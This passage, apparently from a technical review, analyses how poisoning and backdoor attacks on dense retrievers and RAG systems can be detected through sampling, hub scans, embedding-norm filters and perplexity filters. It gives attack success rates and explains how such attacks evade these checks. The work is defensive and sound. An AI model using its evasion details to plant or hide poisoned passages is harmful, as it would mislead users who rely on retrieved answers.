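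The arithmetic supports the claim about targeted poisoning, but the claim about untargeted poisoning is less certain. It depends on the retriever and on whether anyone looks at the search results or only at an accuracy score.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose an attack affects a share f of all queries. A query chosen at random escapes it with probability 1 − f, and n independent random queries all escape it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that n checks find at least one affected query is therefore

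P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks. The table applies the formula to some of the attacks described above, counting a query as affected if a planted text reaches the top results (the cut-off varies between studies).

| Attack | Share of queries affected | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 attack, 50 passages, Contriever, finance questions | 94% | 2 |
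| GASLITE, 100 untargeted passages, most retrievers | 5% to 20% | 59 to 14 |
| 2023 attack, one passage, ANCE | 1% | 299 |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG, on questions it does not target | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| Hypothetical attack on one query in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

On many retrievers other than Contriever, an untargeted attack can aim at all queries and still reach only a small share of them. But someone could look through 59 sets of results in an afternoon, while nobody is likely to look through 30,000.

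The PoisonedRAG row shows that narrow attacks can also affect untargeted questions. Zou and colleagues found that this happens when the question shares keywords or context with a planted text. For example, the retriever also returned a planted text about the number of Death Stars in Star Wars when someone asked how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has.

Accuracy tests are even less sensitive than inspection. An attack that affects one query in 10,000 can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The usual Natural Questions test set has 3,452 queries. For a system that finds the right passage 68% of the time, the standard error on that set is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 3,452), or about 0.8 percentage points, which is 80 times the largest possible drop.

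An operator can avoid this sampling error by running the same queries every time, since an unchanged system should return the same results. But a set of 3,452 queries has only a 29% chance of including an affected query. If it does include one, the operator still has to distinguish it from queries whose results changed because of new legitimate documents.

The formula also assumes that checkers recognise every poisoned result they see. If they recognise each one only with probability d, the effective share is f × d. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a plausible wrong answer may not be. If checkers recognise only one in ten poisoned results, the hypothetical attack takes about 300,000 checks to find.

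However, people can notice an absurd answer even when the query is obscure. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recall in *Glue pizza and eat rocks* how Google Search advised a user whose cheese was not sticking to their pizza to try "non-toxic glue". The advice came from a prank post on Reddit, not an attack. Although the question was very narrow, the answer made the news, and Google scaled back its AI answers after errors of this kind.

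Large systems also have many more people who might notice a bad result than any test team does. At f = 0.0001, a search engine with ten million queries a day would return poisoned results 1,000 times a day. The attack studies measure what the system returns, not how people react to it, so it is unclear whether any of those users would notice and complain.

Finally, operators can test subjects that an attacker might choose, such as their own products or the candidates in an election, instead of checking at random. The right subject is hard to guess, but if they test it and the attack affects half of the queries on it, five checks give a 97% chance of finding the attack. GASLITE affected more than half on most retrievers.

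### Junk in the results and lost accuracy

Zhong and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appears in the top 20 results. A single planted passage pushes out only the passage that would otherwise have come 20th. If the right passage ranked higher, it stays in the top 20, and a test that checks only whether it is there gives the same result as before. A 94% attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that 94% of searches fail, and a standard accuracy test can miss the planted passages.

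Users also see junk passages only if they look far enough down the list of results. Zhong and colleagues estimate that, with ten passages carrying their conspiracy slogan, users would see it within two or three queries, but this assumes users read all 20 results.

In RAG, users often see only the final answer, so whether they notice an attack depends as much on the attacker's message as on the number of queries affected. In one example from Tan and colleagues' untargeted attack on RAG systems, a user asks about the weather and gets a death threat, which is hard to overlook. In another, a user asks for a party plan and gets one with a McDonald's theme, which they might take for a quirk of the language model.

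Some accuracy measures do fall when planted texts outrank the right passage. One is nDCG@10, which gives less credit the lower the right passage ranks in the top ten. For a query with one right passage, the score is 1 if that passage ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second and 0.36 if it ranks sixth. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), planting five texts for each query cut the average nDCG@10 from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers. The drop is roughly what we would expect if the planted texts took the first five places and moved everything else down.

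Targeted poisoning can therefore damage search badly for the people it affects. Every query in that experiment was a target, but if only one query in 10,000 suffered the same damage, the average score would fall only from 0.7130 to 0.71296. An operator would do better to look for individual queries whose scores have collapsed, although this works only if the test set includes a targeted query.

### A backdoor that responds to grammatical errors

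Long and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of a system's behaviour on clean and triggered queries. Their attack corrupts the retriever's training data as well as the corpus. The trigger is a grammatical error in the query, such as a wrong verb form or a missing article.

The attack has two stages. First, the attacker adds grammatical errors to both the question and the passage that answers it in 20% of the training examples, imitating errors found in a set of student essays. Each question stays paired with its correct passage. Training pulls matching questions and passages together, so the retriever learns to associate errors in one with errors in the other. Second, the attacker plants ungrammatical passages in the retrieval corpus. In the main experiment, these were 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages with errors added, or 0.048% of a corpus of 21 million.

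The table compares a normal DPR retriever with the backdoored version on five sets of questions. In each cell with two figures, the normal model's figure comes first.

| Question set | Right passage in top 5, clean queries | Planted passage in top 5, clean queries | Planted passage in top 5, queries with errors (backdoored model only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.50% / 67.37% | 0.53% / 0.53% | 18.92% |
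| WebQuestions | 59.50% / 59.74% | 0.05% / 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.88% / 68.88% | 0.14% / 0.43% | 8.79% |
| TriviaQA | 70.51% / 71.09% | 0.11% / 0.79% | 41.89% |
| SQuAD | 33.48% / 34.06% | 0.20% / 1.46% | 52.22% |

A routine accuracy test would not reveal this backdoor, because the backdoored model was about one point worse than the normal model on two question sets and slightly better on the other three. The normal model also sometimes returned planted passages, probably because they were altered Wikipedia passages and some were relevant to the question.

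The attack looks stealthiest on Natural Questions, where the backdoor did not increase the share of clean queries that returned a planted passage. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, that share rose about sevenfold but remained small.

On Natural Questions, the backdoored model found the right passage for 67.37% of clean queries and 47.89% of queries with errors. Errors could make a query harder for any retriever. The main results don't include the normal model's performance on the same queries with errors, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from the backdoor.

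Long and colleagues also report a stricter measure, safe retrieval accuracy, which counts a query as a success only if the top results include the right passage and no planted one. The right passage was in the top 50 results for 77% of TriviaQA queries with errors, only six points lower than for clean queries. But planted passages also appeared for 73%, and safe retrieval accuracy was 22%. Anyone who checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen a modest decline and missed most of the problem.

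The backdoor was easier to notice when Long and colleagues trained the retriever using only "hard negatives" as counterexamples. These are wrong passages that closely resemble right ones. The backdoored model then returned planted passages for 14.47% of clean WebQuestions queries. Its accuracy on clean queries was 60.24%, slightly above the normal model's 59.50%, so it would have passed an accuracy test. But a person who looked through the results of 20 clean queries would have had about a 95% chance of seeing a planted passage. The operator chooses the training method, so the attacker can't be sure how often clean queries will return planted passages.

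The trigger is also common. Long and colleagues chose grammatical errors for that reason, and they acknowledge that a trigger can be too frequent to stay hidden. If one query in ten contained errors like those in the experiment, planted passages would reach the top five for about 2.4% of all Natural Questions queries and 6.5% of SQuAD queries. Random checks of real traffic would then need about 125 queries at the first rate, or 45 at the second, for a 95% chance of finding a planted passage. Tests built from carefully edited questions could miss the attack indefinitely, so test queries should include the mistakes that users make.

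### Clean queries and trigger attacks

Attacks that plant passages without changing the retriever can also cause clean queries to return those passages. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual measure, which compares how often clean and triggered queries return at least one planted passage. For BadRAG, the share of clean queries that did so was highest on Contriever, at 0.43%.

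Planted passages appear for 99.9% of triggered queries and only 0.43% of clean ones, but clean queries are far more numerous. Suppose that one query in 1,000 contains the trigger. Out of 100,000 queries, nearly all of the 100 triggered ones return a planted passage, and so do about 430 of the 99,900 clean ones. Most of the affected queries are therefore ones the attacker didn't target. A reviewer would need to check about 565 random queries to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one, compared with about 3,000 if planted passages appeared only for triggered queries.

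This estimate may overstate the leak in a larger collection, where planted passages would face more competition. But it suggests that how visible a trigger attack is can depend more on how well the attack avoids clean queries than on how rare its trigger is.

Chaudhari and colleagues report that in their main experiments on Phantom, the poisoned passage failed to appear between 0% and 10.7% of the time when the trigger was present. These experiments used only queries with the trigger, so they don't show how often the passage appeared without it. The method penalises similarity to clean queries, but that alone doesn't establish that the passage rarely appeared for them. The triggers were names that users often search for, so the attack can reach more users but also has more chances of being discovered.

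### Passages that come up too often

A passage that appears for many unrelated queries is suspicious even if the right passage still ranks well. Such items are called hubs. Some are harmless and occur because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few points tend to be close neighbours of many others. Attackers can also create them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* cites an attack on image search in which one planted item came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

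The detector, an open-source scanner, runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item reaches the top 20, giving extra weight to high ranks. It then measures how far each count lies above the median. It also groups the queries by meaning and checks whether an item appears across many groups or only a few. Neither step requires knowing the right answers.

Staff can review only a limited number of items, so the developers tested the scanner with a fixed "alert budget", the share of the collection that someone will inspect. They planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In both, nine of the hubs were among the ten items the scanner ranked most suspicious, and all ten were in the top 20. In a collection of financial texts with five planted hubs, the five most suspicious items were the hubs.

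These conditions were favourable because the hubs were optimised vectors, not actual texts. A real passage may match its ideal vector less closely, and would then reach fewer queries and stand out less.

The developers also scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planting any hubs. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages, all presumably harmless. Those passages all scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17, so reviewing only passages above a fixed score might avoid most of that reading. Confirming this would require planting hubs in MS MARCO itself.

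Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to catch. The developers tested ten of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries, and allowed the scan only ten alerts. All ten alerts went to harmless hubs, so the scan caught none of the planted ones. Its AUC was still 0.995, because the planted hubs scored as more suspicious than almost everything else in the collection.

The scan caught all ten when the developers restricted its queries to the targeted topic. An operator who doesn't know the topic would have to scan each one separately, and each scan adds alerts to review. The scanner can sort queries into topics automatically, which makes scanning by topic more practical.

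A text aimed at one question is even harder to detect, because it may be retrieved for only one or two of the sample queries, as many harmless passages are. The developers acknowledge that attacks affecting few queries may evade their statistics.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a related check that flags documents that appear together unusually often across queries. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question might show this pattern if the monitored queries included the targeted question or close paraphrases of it. CorruptRAG needs only one text per question, so it would leave no such group. Genuine passages on the same subject also tend to appear together, so the check could flag them too. *Semantic Chameleon* treats its detection results as exploratory.

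### Passages that come up too rarely

Arzanipour and colleagues describe the opposite approach, a filter that removes documents the retriever returns almost exclusively for a small set of trigger queries. They credit the filter to Tan and colleagues' *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, but this seems to be a mistake. That paper presents an attack and tests only two defences, paraphrasing and removing duplicate text, so it offers no evidence that such a filter works.

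Another difficulty is that most harmless passages are specialised too. If an operator runs all 3,452 Natural Questions test queries and retrieves five passages for each, the results can include at most 17,260 different passages. The collection holds about 2.68 million, so more than 99% of them never appear. A passage about a minor battle should come up only when someone asks about that battle, and a filter that deleted passages for being this specialised would destroy much of the collection's value.

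Operators may learn more from narrow support if they also check what the queries have in common. A genuine passage about the Xbox answers only some questions about it, but a passage planted by a trigger attack is meant to appear whenever a query contains the word, whether the user asks about prices, repairs or release dates. Operators might therefore expose such an attack by grouping queries by the names they contain and looking for passages that rank highly across a whole group. This would do little against a passage written for a single question.

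## Detecting poison by the length of its embedding

A check on embedding length needs no queries, whereas checks of search quality work only if someone runs a query that the attack affects. The retriever has to embed every passage anyway, so the operator can calculate each embedding's length, or norm, once during indexing and look for unusually large norms.

A norm filter is well suited to detecting untargeted attacks on dot-product retrievers, because those attacks need large embedding norms to work well. Targeted attacks can succeed with normal norms, but optimised passages often have large norms even when they target a single topic or question, and the filter can then catch them.

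### Why broad attacks need long vectors

Another way to write the dot product of a query q and a passage p is

q · p = ‖q‖ × ‖p‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The query's norm is the same for every passage, so it has no effect on the ranking. A planted passage can therefore beat its competitors only by having a larger norm or by pointing more nearly in the query's direction.

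A poisoned passage can score well on a single query through the direction of its embedding alone, but not on many different queries. If k query embeddings have norm 1 and are perpendicular to one another, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with each. No passage can have a higher cosine similarity with all of them, because the squares of a vector's cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1.

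Suppose the best genuine passage for each query has a norm of 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the query, which gives it a score of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. A planted passage with norm N can score at most N/√k on all the queries at once. To outrank the best genuine passage on every query, it needs a norm above 1.05√k.

| Queries the passage aims at | Best cosine with all of them | Norm needed to beat a score of 1.05 |
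|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 5.25 |

A poisoned passage that targets one query can have a shorter embedding than a normal passage. One that targets four queries has a longer embedding than usual but might pass for a genuine outlier. One that targets 25 has an embedding three and a half times the normal length, which would be easy to spot.

These numbers are only illustrative, although a normal norm of 1.5 is realistic for Contriever, whose ordinary passages averaged 1.69 in the 2025 reproduction. Real queries are not perpendicular either, especially on retrievers such as E5, where Ben-Tov and Sharif found that embeddings cluster. If every pair of queries has a cosine similarity of r, the best equal cosine rises from 1/√k to

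√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

which never falls below √r. When r is 0.25, a passage aimed at 25 queries needs a norm of about 2 instead of 5.25, and no number of queries pushes the requirement above 2.1. Untargeted poison should therefore stand out less on retrievers whose query embeddings cluster tightly.

### Filtering and clipping

An operator can use norms in two ways. A norm filter removes every passage whose norm is above a threshold. Clipping keeps the passage but shortens its embedding to a maximum norm, α, without changing its direction:

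clipped embedding = E × min(‖E‖, α) / ‖E‖

where E is the passage's original embedding. If α is 1.75, an embedding with norm 1.5 stays as it is. An embedding with norm 5.25 shrinks to a third of its length, so the passage for 25 queries in the example above would score 0.35 instead of 1.05. The passage for one query would lose nothing.

Zhong and colleagues, who proposed clipping, print the fraction in this formula upside down. Their version would lengthen the embedding from 5.25 to 15.75, which would help the attacker. This must be a misprint, because clipping hinders the attacker in their results.

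They tested clipping on Contriever with 50 untargeted passages planted in the Natural Questions collection. In the table, accuracy is the share of queries for which the right passage reached the top 20 without an attack. Attack success is the share for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Maximum norm (α) | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4% | 56.7% |
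| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (same as cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

The last row is equivalent to cosine similarity because a very low maximum leaves all embeddings with the same length, so only their directions affect the ranking.

Clipping stopped most of the attack at every maximum in the table, so the operator doesn't have to find the ideal value. But Zhong and colleagues did not design the passages to evade clipping, so these results are a best case for the defence.

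Clipping at 1.75 lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, or about 6% of the original figure. Strangely, the milder limit of 2.25 lowered it more, by 4.3 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. Clipping lowers the scores only of passages whose embedding norms exceed the limit, so it can push the right passage out of the top 20 only if that passage is over the limit. For at least 4.3% of the queries, then, the right passage must have had a norm above 2.25. A filter with its threshold at 2.25 would have deleted all of those passages, whereas clipping only moved them down the ranking.

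Ben-Tov and Sharif avoided this problem when they tested a norm filter by setting the threshold at the largest norm of any genuine passage, so the filter could not remove any of them. They could do this because they knew which passages were genuine. An operator who takes the largest norm in a collection that already contains poison may set the threshold at the poison's norm. It would be safer to measure norms in a trusted sample, such as an old copy of the collection or documents from a source that outsiders can't edit.

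The operator could also set the threshold at a percentile, but in a large collection this removes many passages. Filtering out the 1% of passages with the longest embeddings in MS MARCO would remove about 88,000, nearly all of them harmless.

Zhong and colleagues call clipping promising but warn that poisoning aimed at a specific set of queries may be harder to detect from embedding norms. They give the same warning about multi-vector retrievers such as ColBERT, which represent each passage with several vectors and so have no single length to check.

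### Targeted passages that are long anyway

Norm filters can catch some targeted attacks, as Ben-Tov and Sharif found when they tested one against GASLITE. They used GASLITE to aim ten passages at each of several topics, on the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Without a filter, these passages reached the top ten results for 99.9% of unseen queries on the topic. The norm filter removed them because their norms were larger than those of genuine passages. A variant of GASLITE adapted to the filter still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after filtering, compared with about 0% for older attacks.

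The filter therefore removed about 90% of the attack's effect, even when the attackers had prepared for the filter. But this result comes from a single retriever, on which attackers can lengthen embeddings unusually easily.

Queries on one topic point in similar directions, so GASLITE's passages probably didn't need such large norms to rank highly. Their norms were large because GASLITE maximises the dot product, which increases with the embedding's length as well as with its alignment to the queries, and the optimisation continues after a passage outranks its competitors.

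The same thing can happen when an attack targets a single known question. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, on the same retriever, the planted passage scores 4.29 for the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", while the best genuine passage scores 1.97. The paper doesn't give the passages' norms, but the scores are enough to work out a minimum.

The query's dot product with itself, which is the square of its norm, is 2.36, so its norm is about 1.53. The planted passage scores 4.29 against the query, and because a cosine can't be greater than 1, its norm must be at least 4.29 / 1.53 = 2.8. The largest genuine norms on this retriever are around 2, so a filter at that level would have caught the passage. But a passage pointing exactly in the query's direction would have ranked first with a norm of only about 1.3.

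A filter would have caught this passage, but clipping might not have stopped it. If the operator had clipped its embedding to a norm of 2, the passage would still have ranked first as long as its cosine similarity with the query was above 0.64. The paper doesn't report that cosine, but GASLITE's single-question passages averaged between 0.83 and 0.97 on retrievers that use cosine similarity.

Clipping works against untargeted passages, which rank highly mainly because their embeddings are long. A passage written for one question also has an embedding that points in a similar direction to the question's, and clipping preserves that direction. Filtering by norm is therefore a stronger defence than clipping against targeted poison with long embeddings, but it does more harm to genuine passages with large norms.

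### Targeted passages of normal length

Attackers who use ordinary prose don't optimise for embedding length, and they may not need to. The table compares GASLITE with the copied questions that Ben-Tov and Sharif attached to toxic statements, on the two versions of Contriever, averaged over 50 questions.

| Retriever and attack | Average score | Reached the top ten | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
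| Contriever, copied question | 1.41 | 96% | 59% |
| Contriever, GASLITE | 3.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Contriever, copied question | 1.62 | 59% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned Contriever, GASLITE | 3.65 | 100% | 100% |

On Contriever, the copied question reached the top ten almost as often as GASLITE did, with less than half the score. If the Hopalong Cassidy query's norm of 1.53 is typical, a score of 1.62 on the fine-tuned version requires a passage norm of at least 1.06, which is well within the normal range. The real norms could be larger, but the attack gives no particular reason to expect that. Black-box PoisonedRAG should depend even less on a large norm, because its false claims are about the subject of the question.

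Long and colleagues also planted passages with ordinary norms. They compared their ungrammatical passages with a sample of 210,000 Wikipedia passages and found the two sets of norms difficult to tell apart. This is to be expected, since the planted passages were Wikipedia text with a few errors added.

The paper's result is weaker evidence about corpus poisoning than it seems, because the attack relied on a backdoored retriever. An attacker who can't change the retriever has to get the same effect from the text alone. The paper also describes using GPT-2 to compute the likelihood scores and the embedding norms. If the norms came from GPT-2 and not from the retriever, we can infer little from them about what a norm filter would have found.

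Attackers can do little to lengthen embeddings in some retrievers, even though these retrievers use the dot product. ANCE, for example, ends with layer normalisation, which rescales each embedding's entries to a standard spread and so tends to make all embeddings about equally long. On ANCE, a toxic statement unrelated to the question scored 698 on average, and GASLITE's optimised passages scored 719, only 3% more. On the original Contriever, GASLITE's passages scored more than seven times as much as the unrelated statement.

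A norm filter would probably find little variation to measure on ANCE, although Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't test one there. ANCE was still vulnerable to targeted attacks, with GASLITE's passages reaching the top ten for 61% of unseen queries on a topic. Operators should therefore check their retriever's scoring rule and how much its embedding norms vary before relying on a norm filter.

### Dot product and cosine similarity compared

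Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a long embedding gives a passage no advantage. Many retrievers that use cosine similarity also rescale every embedding to a norm of 1 before storing it. Planted and genuine passages then have the same length, so a norm filter cannot distinguish them.

If large norms matter mainly to broad attacks, the choice between dot product and cosine similarity should also matter most for those attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results fit this prediction. The table shows GASLITE's average success over the four dot-product retrievers and the five cosine retrievers they tested, where success means that a planted passage reaches the top ten. The middle column excludes the two versions of Contriever because they are so easy to attack.

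| Target | All four dot-product retrievers | Dot-product retrievers except Contriever | Five cosine retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known question, 1 passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One topic, 10 passages | 79% | 58% | 52% |
| Any subject, 100 passages | 42% | 9% | 7% |

When the attack targeted a known question, it was equally successful on dot-product and cosine retrievers. It was about one and a half times as successful on the dot-product retrievers when it targeted a topic, and about six times as successful when it targeted queries on any subject. Nearly all of this gap comes from the two versions of Contriever. The other two dot-product retrievers were only slightly more vulnerable than the cosine ones.

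Two of the nine retrievers share a base model, MPNet, which allows a closer comparison. Ten passages aimed at a topic reached the top ten for 56% of queries on the dot-product version and 27% on the cosine version. The two versions also differ in their training and in how they combine token vectors into one embedding, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference.

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping the same retriever, Contriever, and changing only how it scored passages. They tested BadRAG and Phantom, the two attacks with a fixed trigger word, after both did much worse in the benchmark than in their original papers. In this test, an attack succeeds if the system refuses to answer a question that contains the trigger.

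| Attack and question set | Success with cosine similarity | Success with dot product |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAG, Natural Questions | 35% | 81% |
| BadRAG, HotpotQA | 30% | 77% |
| BadRAG, MS MARCO | 6% | 72% |
| Phantom, Natural Questions | 0% | 97% |
| Phantom, HotpotQA | 0% | 97% |
| Phantom, MS MARCO | 0% | 97% |

With cosine similarity, Phantom failed at retrieval. On Natural Questions, none of its passages reached the top five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dot product gives attackers more room to optimise because it doesn't normalise the embeddings.

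Phantom's formula supports this explanation, because doubling the norm of a passage's embedding doubles the gap between the passage's scores with and without the trigger. Trigger attacks may therefore benefit from longer embeddings despite their narrow scope.

A norm filter may still miss poisoned passages, because a passage can gain an advantage from a norm that is above average but within the range of genuine passages. If genuine norms average 1.5 and the largest are around 2, a passage with a norm near 2 scores about a third higher than a passage of average norm pointing in the same direction. A filter that keeps all genuine passages would also let this one through. Clipping norms at a lower value would reduce the advantage.

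The benchmark ranks passages by cosine similarity unless stated otherwise, so attackers gained no advantage from the long embeddings that a norm filter detects. The filter's failure is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on a dot-product retriever.

In a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity, the absence of long embeddings doesn't show whether poison is targeted or how many queries it might affect. Cosine similarity ignores length, and on Arctic, which uses it, 100 untargeted GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 19% of queries on any subject.

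An operator worried about untargeted poisoning could switch to cosine similarity instead of filtering. On Contriever, this stopped the 2023 attack completely but reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 49.8%, a larger loss than clipping caused. Contriever learned to rank passages by dot product, which probably explains the loss.

A retriever designed for cosine similarity can be as accurate as one designed for dot product. On MS MARCO, the cosine retrievers E5 and Arctic both had an nDCG@10 of about 0.42, slightly above the 0.41 of the fine-tuned Contriever and the dot-product version of MPNet. But switching to cosine similarity offers little protection against an attack on a known question. In the benchmark, where embedding length gave it no advantage, black-box PoisonedRAG still produced the attacker's answer for 62% of its targeted questions.

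## Detecting poison by its perplexity

A perplexity filter needs only the text, whereas how well a norm filter works depends on the retriever. Perplexity filtering works well against gibberish, however many queries the gibberish targets, but poorly against ordinary prose, which an attacker can easily use to target a single question.

### How the score works

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to the last token, n, then

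perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the log-probabilities average −3, the perplexity is e³, or about 20, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An average of −8 gives a perplexity of about 2,980.

Some studies report the average log-probability itself, often under the name "log-likelihood". It ranks texts in the same order of suspicion as perplexity, so the AUC is the same. Scores from different language models are not comparable, because models differ in how well they predict text and how they split it into tokens.

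Averaging can hide a short strange stretch in a long text. The table shows this effect for passages with 50 strange tokens, each with a log-probability of −8, and a varying number of ordinary tokens, each at −3.

| Ordinary tokens | Strange tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,981 |
| 50 | 50 | 245 |
| 150 | 50 | 70 |
| 950 | 50 | 26 |

A passage made entirely of ordinary tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Adding 50 strange tokens to 150 ordinary ones would raise it only to 70, which a harmless list of names might also reach. Adding them to 950 ordinary tokens would barely change the perplexity.

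Windowed scores address this problem. The filter splits the text into short windows, scores each one separately and keeps the highest score. With four windows of 50 tokens for the 200-token passage, a window that contains exactly the strange tokens scores 2,981. If the strange tokens are split evenly between two windows, each scores only 245, so overlapping the windows helps.

Scoring a text window by window gives a long text more chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of harmless windows score above the threshold, independently of one another. A harmless text with four windows then has a 3.9% chance of being flagged, and one with 20 windows has an 18% chance. To keep the false-positive rate down, the operator has to set a higher threshold for windows than for whole passages.

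### Setting the threshold

As with a norm filter, the operator can set the threshold from a sample of trusted text. If the threshold is the sample's maximum perplexity, a single odd passage can push it so high that the filter misses most poison. Setting it at the 99th percentile avoids that problem but flags about 1% of harmless passages.

That 1% is unlikely to be random. Tables, chemical names, computer code and quotations in other languages are all hard to predict, so a filter that deletes surprising text may remove most of a collection's code but few of its news articles. Short texts also tend to score higher, because the model has little context for the first few tokens. An operator can reduce both problems by setting separate thresholds for different sources and lengths.

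### From jailbreak prompts to search collections

Zou and colleagues borrowed the filter from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. They cite *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023). Some jailbreaks add an optimised string to a harmful request, and the string looks like random characters and fragments of words. Few ordinary requests look like that, so perplexity is a natural way to detect these jailbreaks.

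These strings and the 2023 poisoned passages are made with closely related methods, which both use gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Zhong and colleagues proposed the same kind of check for search collections in the same year. They got near-perfect separation with GPT-2 when they scored ten passages built for Natural Questions on Contriever.

This test was simpler than the one they ran on clipping, because they plotted the scores but didn't choose a threshold or measure how often the attack succeeded after filtering. Still, Long and colleagues got the same result when they scored ten passages from this attack against 210,000 Wikipedia passages. Ten is a small sample, but the text is so garbled that a larger one would probably produce the same result.

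### Why text for one question can read normally

Unlike an average of many queries, a single known question is already natural text with a suitable embedding. If the retriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, a copy of the question has the same embedding, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. If the encoders differ, the match may not be exact, but a copy is still a good starting point.

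Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the question into the poisoned text and follows it with a false passage. In the example about OpenAI's CEO, that passage is worded normally and begins, "In 2024, OpenAI witnessed a surprising leadership change."

The false claim itself adds little to a passage's perplexity, because perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not whether they are true. Suppose a 50-token passage contains one very unlikely token, such as the wrong person's name, with a log-probability of −10, while the other 49 tokens average −3. The perplexity is 23, compared with 20 if the name had been as predictable as the rest. Later mentions of the name would probably be more predictable, since it has already appeared.

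Attacks on a topic or a trigger word have no single question to copy and rely on optimised strings. A perplexity filter should therefore be more useful against these attacks than against PoisonedRAG, even though PoisonedRAG is also targeted.

### Tests on readable poison

Zou and colleagues calculated the perplexity of every clean text in their collections and every text planted by PoisonedRAG. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym later tested a GPT-2 filter and got consistent results.

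More surprisingly, the AUC was only slightly higher for the white-box version, in which token swapping alters the copied question, than for the black-box version. Averaging may explain part of this. If the altered question is about 10 tokens long and the false passage about 30, the proportions are the same as in the 200-token example above. Even if the altered question were pure gibberish at −8 per token, the whole text would have a perplexity of only 70. The search also starts from a readable question, so some of the original wording may survive. A windowed score might separate the two versions better.

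The paper attributes its perplexity scores to cl100k_base, a tokeniser in OpenAI's tiktoken software. But a tokeniser splits text into tokens and doesn't assign probabilities to them. Some language model must have supplied the probabilities, and the description of the test doesn't name it. The finding is plausible given how the texts were made, but it would be hard to reproduce exactly.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring in the same way, so the same reservation applies. The paper studies GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model first turns the documents into a network of entities and their relations. The attack plants text that asserts a false relation. One example replaces a technique used by the Stuxnet malware with a different technique. This can corrupt the answers to both "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the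 malware Stuxnet", because both depend on the same relation.

The attack made the system answer 81% to 98% of the targeted questions incorrectly, depending on the dataset. When GPT-4o wrote the planted texts, the perplexity filter had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. When a Llama model wrote them, the AUC was 0.68. Even then, a threshold that caught 80% of the poison also flagged 60% of the clean text. Flagging texts at random would flag 80% of the clean text to catch as much poison, so perplexity helped, but far too little to make the filter useful.

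The attack and its targets were the same in both cases, so the gap between the two AUCs probably reflects the model that wrote the text. The test also shows that a planted text can affect the answers to several related questions while still reading as ordinary prose, although GraphRAG retrieves text somewhat differently from a standard dense retriever.

Liang and colleagues had expected perplexity to be more useful, citing earlier work in which text from language models had higher perplexity than human writing. It could plausibly have lower perplexity instead, because language models tend to produce likely words. In that case, a filter that flags only high scores would tend to miss poisoned text written by a language model. Flagging very low scores as well would also catch harmless documents, many of which now contain text from language models.

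Long and colleagues tested a different kind of readable poison, Wikipedia passages with grammatical errors added. Under GPT-2, the average log-likelihoods of 100 such passages were hard to distinguish from those of the 210,000 genuine ones. The attack adds errors at a rate of about 10%. If tokens average a log-likelihood of −3 and the errors lower 10 in every 100 from −3 to −6, perplexity rises only from 20 to 27.

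Adding more errors would make the passages easier to detect. Long and colleagues found that a higher error rate did little to increase the attack's success, so an attacker has no strong reason to add more. Using a grammar checker instead of perplexity would also flag many legitimate documents that contain mistakes, and a defender wouldn't necessarily know that grammatical errors were the trigger.

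### Nonsense with a moderate score

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. The attack in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* produces passages that are useless to readers but have much lower perplexity than the gibberish from earlier attacks. The paper tested it by taking the top-ranked document for each of up to 100 queries per dataset and creating a planted document with a similar embedding. The attack used only the top-ranked document, not the query.

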